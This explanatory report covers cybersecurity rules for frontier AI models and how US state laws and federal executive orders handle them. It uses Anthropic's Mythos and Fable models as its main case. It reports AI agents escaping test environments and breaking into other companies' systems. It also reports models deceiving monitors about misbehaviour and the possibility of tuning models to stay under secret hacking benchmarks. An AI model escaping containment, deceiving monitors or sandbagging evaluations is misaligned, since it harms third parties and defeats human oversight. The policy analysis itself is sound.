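# Cybersecurity rules for frontier AI models and how they fit with general AI safety law

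## What can these models do, and what kinds of legal duty apply to them?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, though each law has its own definition. Familiar examples come from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Developers train these models to do many things, including writing and correcting software. By 2026, the best of them could find security flaws that human experts had missed for decades and write working attacks on those flaws. A cyber-capable model is one that can do this well enough to matter for security. Governments have responded with statutes, orders and requests. Some of these deal only with cybersecurity, while others are general AI safety laws written to address a wider range of disasters, including those caused by cyberattacks.

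### One flaw in OpenBSD

Most of the rules depend on four terms from computer security, which can all be explained with one real flaw. OpenBSD is an operating system that has a reputation for being hard to break into, and organisations use it to run firewalls. In 1998 its developers added a feature for handling messages that arrive with pieces missing. The sending machine keeps a list of the gaps and updates it whenever the receiving machine reports which stretches have arrived. The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but it never checked the start.

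An attacker can exploit that omission by reporting a start about two billion positions away from any real one (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, and over that distance the sign comes out wrong. The machine therefore calculates that the false start lies both before the gap and beyond everything received so far, which is impossible for a genuine start. The code then deletes the only gap on its list and tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and the machine crashes.

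The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. In this case, an attacker could shut down a stranger's computer just by connecting to it. The false report is an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability. For 27 years the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that OpenBSD's maintainers did not know about it and so had no fix. They have since issued a correction, called a patch, which protects only the machines whose owners install it.

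A maintainer writing a patch and a criminal writing an exploit both need to know which check is missing. Carlini and colleagues report that they did not set out to train their model for security work; general gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both patching and exploiting. The model could also build exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet fixed, so releasing a patch does not end the danger at once. A legislator therefore can't ban the skill without making models worse at repairing software. A law can, however, influence who gets the skill first and how much time defenders have before everyone else gets it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but say attackers could have it in the short run if laboratories release models carelessly. Their employer sells the model, though the short-run warning does little to promote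 it.

### The Mythos announcement

Cyber-capable models became a matter for heads of government agencies in April 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and its decision not to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of serious flaws the model had found in the thousands, and no major operating system or web browser was free of them.

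Carlini and colleagues extrapolated the figure of "thousands" from 198 of the model's reports, which security contractors hired by Anthropic had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Outsiders could check very little, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, a sort of digital fingerprint, of some of its findings, so that readers could later confirm that it had them in April.

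The number of working exploits the model built was probably more alarming than the number of flaws it found. Automated tools have hunted for bugs for decades, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that attackers were still held back because building a working exploit is a separate and slower job than finding a bug. Anthropic tested exploit-building on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers re-ran the experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched all of these flaws in its next version, so the test measures skill at attacking known flaws in one program. It doesn't show how the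 model would fare against a company network with people defending it.

Still, the jump is large, and it contributed to the decision to hold the model back. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to build exploits, and in particular to join partial exploits into a complete attack, as one of the primary reasons. The need for expertise had also limited attackers, and that limit was weakening too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by the morning.

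The company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to be able to repair their systems before models of similar skill became common. It would not release the model generally until safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic was by then already discussing the model with US officials. That same month, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the chief executives of the largest American banks to warn them about it, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Anthropic, a private company, was deciding who could use the model to look for security flaws in the financial system. The Federal Reserve was among those waiting, and it went without access for at least three months after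 the warning.

The episode also influenced the White House, which had until then preferred to leave AI developers alone. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that Mythos helped inspire a draft order that President Trump at first backed away from. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, lists the model among the reasons for Executive Order 14409, which Trump did sign on 2 June (*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

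### One model, two products

On 9 June, a week after that order, Anthropic released a model of Mythos's class for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how it sold one model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen each request. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, or about certain biology and chemistry, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic provided Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies.

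Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models went offline within days, after the Commerce Department used export controls against them, and were back by 1 July. Anthropic has kept the pairing through two upgrades. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the versions released on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

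Anthropic can also change the boundary between the two products on its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September version lets any Fable user search source code for vulnerabilities, while the classifiers still block riskier requests. In October the company split its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access.

This design makes rules harder to draft. A legal threshold based on what the underlying model can do will cover both Fable and Mythos, although a member of the public can do much less with Fable than a vetted bank can with Mythos. The classifiers are also separate from the model, so someone who stole Fable's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the classifiers and would then have Mythos.

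### Five things a law might demand

The possible duties on a developer fall into five kinds.

- Protect the model from theft. For example, a developer must store the weights where neither an intruder nor a single disloyal employee can copy them.
- Test what it can do. For example, a developer must measure, or let a government agency measure, how well a new model builds exploits before releasing it.
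- Limit who gets it. For example, a developer may offer the unrestricted version to vetted banks and power companies only.
- Handle the flaws it finds. For example, a developer whose model discovers a hole in OpenBSD must tell the maintainers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.
- Contain it, and report when it causes an intrusion. For example, a developer must run hacking tests in a sealed environment, and must notify an authority if the model gets out and enters somebody else's computers.

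The last of these is plausible. Anthropic disclosed that its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had broken out of their test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems, as Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*.

A developer can do well on one of these duties and badly on another, since even perfect protection against theft does not stop a model from escaping on its own. The duties can also conflict. Testing for hacking skill means telling a model to hack, so a law that requires more tests creates more opportunities for escape and should also address containment. Giving more defenders access leads to the discovery of more flaws, and volunteers who maintain free software were already receiving reports of flaws faster than they could patch them. Once an open-weight model is published, anyone can download its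 weights, so protection from theft and limits on access have almost no effect, and most of the protection has to come from testing before release.

### Law, request and promise

Each of these duties can be voluntary or legally binding, and press accounts often blur the difference. Three measures that restrict who may use a powerful model illustrate this. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners in April under its own policy, which it could change. In Executive Order 14409, the President asked developers to choose such early recipients together with the government, but a developer may decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its statutory power over exports to direct Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic was legally required to comply.

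Binding law includes statutes written specifically for AI, orders that agencies issue under older statutes, and ordinary criminal law. In section 4 of his order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions would rely on existing statutes, which bind everyone whether or not the order remains in effect.

An executive request is weaker, though the wording of an executive order can hide this. Order 14409 does contain commands, but they are addressed to federal agencies. The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which a developer may show the government certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Another clause bars reading that part of the order as authority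 for a licensing system, in which a model could not be sold without official approval.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out an obvious weakness in the new order, which is that a major developer can decline and leave its models unexamined. A later president can also withdraw the order. President Biden's order on AI safety, signed in October 2023, lasted until 20 January 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nonetheless stresses how many formal processes the new order sets up, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency. Such processes can make a request hard to refuse.

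A company's promise is the hardest of these duties to enforce. Anthropic has posted hashes of software flaws and promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it to the software's maintainers. It has also warned that it may have to relax its practice of having humans review every report before sending it, and has promised to announce any such change. These commitments are useful and more specific than much legislation, but if Anthropic broke them, an overwhelmed maintainer would have little recourse except publicity.

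### General laws and specific rules

Most general AI safety laws in the United States are transparency laws, which give company promises some legal weight. A transparency law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The safety framework is the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. The developer largely chooses the tests and precautions, but the law requires it to publish them. If the statute also requires the developer to follow its published framework, failing to do so is a violation of the law.

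A general AI safety law is general because it is based on the size of the harm. Most of the US state laws define catastrophic risk by a number of casualties or an amount of damage, which an engineered biological virus, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped control could each reach. A cyber rule addresses one ability and usually requires one act. The classified tests under Order 14409, for instance, cover only hacking skill, so a model that could help design a biological virus but hacked poorly would fall outside them. A general law, in turn, may not cover smaller harms. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash machines, which is a nuisance for most owners but far short of a catastrophe, and a duty to publish a framework does not by itself require anyone to tell OpenBSD about the flaw.

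The Congressional Research Service describes the difference between the Biden and Trump orders as a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from outside attack. That describes the politics fairly, but safety and security are hard to separate in practice. Protecting AI from outside attack covers only the duty to prevent theft, whereas most of the cyber provisions in the new order deal with what AI might help someone do to other people's systems. When a model breaks out of a hacking test and enters another company's systems, that company suffers a security breach, which is also evidence about the model's alignment for its developer. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

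## What do US state AI safety laws already require on cyber risk?

Four US states (California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut) have passed laws aimed at developers of frontier models. Each law treats a cyberattack as one of several ways a model could cause a disaster, and none is a cybersecurity statute. A developer's duties on hacking therefore depend heavily on a few words in a definition.

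California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions word for word. New York lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced its text before it took effect through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). Connecticut's rules for frontier developers take up about five pages of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a 74-page statute that also covers companion chatbots.

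Commentators disagree about whether Connecticut belongs in the group. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts only the other three states. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from Disclose.io, a project that urges organisations to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies, counts four and states that each requires a published safety framework. That is wrong about Connecticut, whose law contains no such requirement. In *Connecticut's AI legislation*, the law firm Davis Polk also interprets the frontier provisions as protecting only whistleblowers.

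| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 1 October 2026 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Same |
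| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | None |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1,000 per violation |
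| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The figure of 10²⁶ operations counts the computation used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and has no direct connection with the model's skill at hacking. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

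In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with enough revenue to count as large must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The main penalty clauses in all three states also cover only large developers. A heavily funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and illegally conceal an incident without owing the civil penalty.

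New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file that names its owners and a contact person. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Neither state reviews the model before accepting the statement, so the requirement is not a licensing scheme.

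### When does hacking count as a catastrophic risk?

Most of the duties in the three larger laws concern catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term decides how much of the cyber problem they reach. A danger has to meet several conditions. It must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work with the model must contribute materially to the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Finally, the model must have done one of three things:

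- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Helping a human is enough for a model to fall under the weapons of mass destruction item, but the cyberattack item applies only if the model carries out the attack more or less by itself. Suppose a criminal gang uses an exploit from a model to shut down a power grid in winter, and 200 people die. The death toll is well above the threshold of 50, but the cyberattack item doesn't cover the attack because the gang ran it. If the gang instead told an AI agent to take down the grid and left it alone for two days, the item would probably cover the same deaths.

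That is an odd place to draw the line, because much of what alarmed governments about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was that people without expertise could get working exploits from it. The Legislature clearly had human attackers in mind, since its findings list hacking with AI among the possible catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", but the operative definition is narrower. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, and the law does not define "meaningful", so an attorney general could argue that a criminal who types one instruction is not meaningfully supervising the model. That argument gets weaker the more closely the criminal directs the work.

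The money threshold is also hard to apply to cyberattacks. "Property" includes intangible property, so data that an attacker wipes could count, but a fall in the victim's share price does not. The income that a hospital or an airline loses during an outage is harder to classify because it isn't obviously property, and outages are a large part of what cyberattacks cost. The damage must also come from a single incident, so a model that drained the accounts of thousands of small firms over a year might do $1 billion of damage without any one incident coming close to the threshold.

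All of the laws also exclude some dangers from their definitions. Information that a model outputs does not count if people could already find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a published exploit that the model repeats would not count. Lawful federal government activity is also excluded, such as an intelligence agency's own lawful use of a cyber-capable model.

### What is a cyberattack?

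California, New York and Illinois use the word "cyberattack" without defining it. Under Connecticut's definition, someone must get into a computer or network without permission, or "in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and must also impair the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

Because of the first part, a bank that hires a firm to test its network by breaking into it has not suffered a cyberattack. The other three statutes don't state that distinction, so readers have to infer it. Most lawyers surely would, but an AI agent running an authorised test overnight does act without much human supervision, and under the text of those statutes only the scale of the harm distinguishes it from an attacker's agent.

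The second part makes Connecticut's definition narrower than ordinary usage because it omits harm to confidentiality, such as when a spy copies a company's files but leaves everything running. The law could still cover some of those cases as conduct that would be theft if a human did it. Connecticut also omits the item on models that evade control, so harm caused by an escaped model would be covered only if it fit under the weapons item or the item on unsupervised attacks and crimes.

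Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not passed, takes a much broader approach. The incidents it would have large developers treat as a "critical risk" include a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The bill has a higher threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it would still cover the example of the gang and the power grid because the model only has to assist the attack. It has no condition about human oversight and, as Disclose.io points out, does not mention authorisation.

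Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's wording because Michigan's is so broad that it could give developers a reason to refuse legitimate security work. The complaint is fair because Michigan's wording lacks an authorisation test, but that doesn't justify dropping the word "assisted". A definition with both "assisted" and an authorisation test would cover a criminal who uses a model as a tool and exclude a tester who has the owner's permission. No state has enacted such a definition. In August 2026, the Michigan bill was in a House committee. An Illinois bill with the same phrase as Michigan's had been in committee since April 2025, and Illinois had adopted California's wording instead.

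Connecticut's definition is better, but it imposes no duty on developers to assess or prevent cyberattacks. It mainly affects which employees the act protects and which of their warnings it covers.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

A critical safety incident, in California, New York and Illinois alike, is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
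- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

The item on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm, but the others require an injury or a catastrophe. That is unusual for security reporting rules, which are mostly meant to give early warning. If thieves copied the complete weights of a cyber-capable model, the developer would not have to file a critical safety incident report in any of the three states until someone was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe.

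California's SB 53 uses a broader definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower provisions, which covers theft of model weights that results in property damage, even if nobody is injured. Connecticut has similar wording. The broader definition helps determine which employees are protected, namely those whose job is to manage such risks, but it doesn't require the company to report the theft.

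The states' reporting deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. After a break-in, engineers often need days or weeks to work out what happened, and a California developer could argue that it had not discovered the incident until they finished. That argument would fail in New York and Illinois. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

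Developers send their ordinary reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California, and to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. In New York, the reports will go to an office being created inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That office can also write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, so it could extend the state's incident duties without new legislation, provided the rules fit the act's purposes.

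None of these reports is public, and all three states exempt them from their freedom of information laws for the sensible reason that a description of a security failure can help the next attacker. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a company that has disclosed no failures has had any. KQED, a California public broadcaster, noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence did not show they had had none.

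### How well must a developer protect its weights?

Protecting model weights is the only purely defensive cyber duty in these laws. California, New York and Illinois all require, in the same words, that a large developer's framework cover how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

The statutes set no standard of protection. In California and Illinois, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" cybersecurity, and in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company with weak security meets the duty to publish if it describes that security honestly. A separate duty to comply with the framework makes its commitments binding. A developer that promised to require two people to approve any copying of model weights would break the law by letting one engineer copy them alone,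 even if nobody stole anything.

This arrangement rewards vague promises, and the redaction rules make them harder to spot. A developer may redact whatever it needs to protect its own cybersecurity, as long as it keeps the full text for five years and, where it can do so safely, describes the character of the redaction and the reason for it. Publishing a complete plan of the defences would be foolish, so someone has to read the unredacted version, and only Illinois requires an outsider to do so. From 2028, its auditors must have access to that version and no financial interest in the developer.

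The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It more naturally refers to weights the developer has not published, which would cover Claude Fable's weights even after launch and exclude open-weight models, whose weights are already public. It could also refer to the weights of models the developer has not yet launched. The duty would then end when a model like Fable went on sale, even though its weights would still be on the company's servers and just as attractive to thieves. Connecticut does not require developers to secure weights.

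### A model that finds thousands of flaws and harms no one

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold. In tests, the model finds 5,000 serious vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, but nobody exploits them. Anthropic reported roughly this about Mythos Preview in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

The company's framework applies first. It must describe how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, so a framework with no test for hacking skill would be hard to defend. If the new model crosses the company's own threshold, the company must take the precautions it promised for that case. It must also review those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, to the extent its framework provides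 for this.

Now suppose the developer gives the model to a dozen banks and software makers so that they can search their own systems. SB 53 counts that as deployment, even with so few customers, because third parties are getting the model for use. By the time it hands the model over, the developer must publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It wouldn't have to publish this report if it gave the model to a testing firm purely for evaluation or kept the model in-house.

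If the company keeps the model in-house, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The company must not tell the public that the model is harmless if its tests show otherwise. If an employee on its risk team reasonably believes that the plans for the model create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the employee can report this to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

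The 5,000 flaws themselves trigger very few legal requirements. They are not a critical safety incident, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived anyone, so no reporting deadline applies. No state requires the company to tell the makers of the affected software, and no official has to approve the release. If its framework permits, the company could publish the required report and start selling the unrestricted model to everyone later the same day.

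Small changes in the facts can decide whether the company must report, and more serious events do not always require a report. If a burglar used one of the exploits to shut down a hospital's computers and three patients died, the company would probably not have to report it, because a human ran the attack and the death toll was far below the threshold. If the model escaped during a test and disrupted the same hospital, and one patient was injured, the company would have to report the loss of control. If the escaped model did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the company would not have to report unless it could see that the model had deceived it.

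From 1 January 2027, New York will impose nearly the same duties on this company, and Illinois will impose some of them. Illinois's framework duty does not begin until 2028, but the delay matters little for a company that already publishes a framework to satisfy California. The yearly audit that Illinois will also require from 2028 is a larger change. The auditor must judge whether the company complied with the act's transparency section and whether its internal controls work, but the act does not require the auditor to run the model and count the exploits.

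### Enforcement so far

Only California's framework and reporting duties have been in force long enough for a case to arise, but the state's largest action against a frontier developer relies mainly on older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

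According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's account does not mention SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, yet had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

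The definitions may explain the choice. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, which falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The item on deception looks more promising, because the complaint describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). To use it, though, the state would have to prove a materially increased catastrophic risk and show that the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it.

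The available remedies are a likelier reason. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty but not a court order against a developer's practices. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which the older laws allow him to request. Fines under those laws are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The SB 53 penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a court order could cost them far more.

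SB 53 expressly leaves other laws in place, so it does not block this route, and states without a frontier law can take a similar one. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI over the same intrusion came in August, before California's (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI told Boone that the California suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

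The case also partly supports an older criticism of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require them. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion itself on 21 July, but Bonta's investigators then obtained the much higher count of incidents, and his office served a subpoena on 30 September.

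*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic design, in which the state trusts companies to manage the risks they understand best and then checks their claims. It also argues that California should make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The reporting thresholds hinder this, because a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of these incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with company names removed.

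## What has the US federal government asked of developers?

Congress has not passed a law like California's SB 53, so no federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. The executive branch has made requests instead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine the models that are best at hacking before other organisations get them. In September he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The order's requests concern only cyber capability, while the accord covers AI safety in general and includes one promise about hacking that is broader than anything in the state laws.

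### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump pulled a draft of the order in May and signed the final version on 2 June. Its requests to developers are all in section 3, except for an invitation to help with a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure around it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, led the work. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although Commerce has its own body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

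For a developer that takes part, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a set threshold.
2. Officials assess the model with classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and compare the result with the threshold.
3. If the model passes the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
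4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to secure critical infrastructure.

The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Federal Register text is ambiguous and might also give the NSA director the final say on each model, because it assigns the director "such a determination" right after a sentence that mentions both the threshold and the designation of models.

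This threshold depends on how well a model can hack, whereas the one in the state laws depends on the computation used in training. A small model could therefore be a covered frontier model if it hacks well, while an enormous one that hacks badly would be excluded. This matches the danger better, provided the tests measure hacking skill reliably.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or just badly enough to stay under the threshold. But a developer that can't see the threshold can't work out in advance whether its model will cross it, so it has to ask. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much feedback to give.

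The 30-day period is a maximum, so one day of access would fit the wording. It ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no minimum gap between those two releases, so a developer could follow every step and still give defenders only a weekend. This is a strange omission, because hospitals and banks would be using that gap to find and fix their own flaws.

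Section 3 also gives officials no power to act on what they find. If the NSA concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the developer and ask for more time, but the developer could still release the model on schedule.

Models that are never released are another weak spot. A developer may ask for an assessment of any model under development, but the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from an internal test. A review shortly before launch can easily come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

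Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for the development, publication, release or distribution of a model. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government or any other person. A rural hospital left off the list of trusted partners couldn't sue under the order to get on it. A developer whose model leaked from a government office couldn't sue for a breach of the order either, even though the order calls for protections on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer would need another basis for a claim, such as a signed nondisclosure agreement.

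### Mythos under the June procedure

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its launch partners on 7 April, before the June procedure existed. If the procedure had been in place and Anthropic had agreed to take part, officials could have had the model from 8 March, run their own tests and suggested partners. The Federal Reserve, which had to wait for access, could have asked to be included as a partner.

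The list of partners might also have been different. Anthropic's launch partners included some very large companies that already have big security teams. Section 2 of the order directs officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have few specialists and old software, and a developer choosing partners alone has less reason to consider them. It is unclear whether they could use such a model well without expert help.

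The order has no rule for settling a disagreement over a partner. If officials had wanted a foreign bank removed from the list and Anthropic had wanted to keep it, section 3 would have left them to negotiate.

### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and officials had scheduled a staff-level meeting for the next day. The framework includes the 30-day preview from the order. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

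The framework itself is not classified, so withholding it was the White House's choice. On 18 August, *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covered responses to that choice (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

The argument for secrecy is strong for the test questions and the threshold but much weaker for the rest. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during its preview. An agency that spies on foreign computers has an obvious use for a model that breaks into computers, and outsiders can't check whether the framework allows it. Publishing those limits, or how officials choose trusted partners, would not help anyone cheat on a benchmark, and a water company would need to know how partners are chosen before it could apply. Secrecy also puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, since three of their largest competitors have read a draft of a procedure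 that the smaller developers may later have to follow.

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, though nothing in section 3 requires that. Section 3 defines a covered frontier model by cyber capability alone, and its procedure could work for an open-weight model. The developer would show the model to the government, then to the partners, and then publish the weights. An exclusion would be hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others. Many of the best ones come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA, which may be a practical reason for the exclusion but wouldn't explain leaving out American models.

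### The order and accord of 29 September

By late September the administration was under pressure over AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed two documents that are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "super intelligence".

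One executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but places no requirements on developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order applies to official communications and documents and leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. The definition could become important if Congress or an agency later used it to decide which systems a rule covers.

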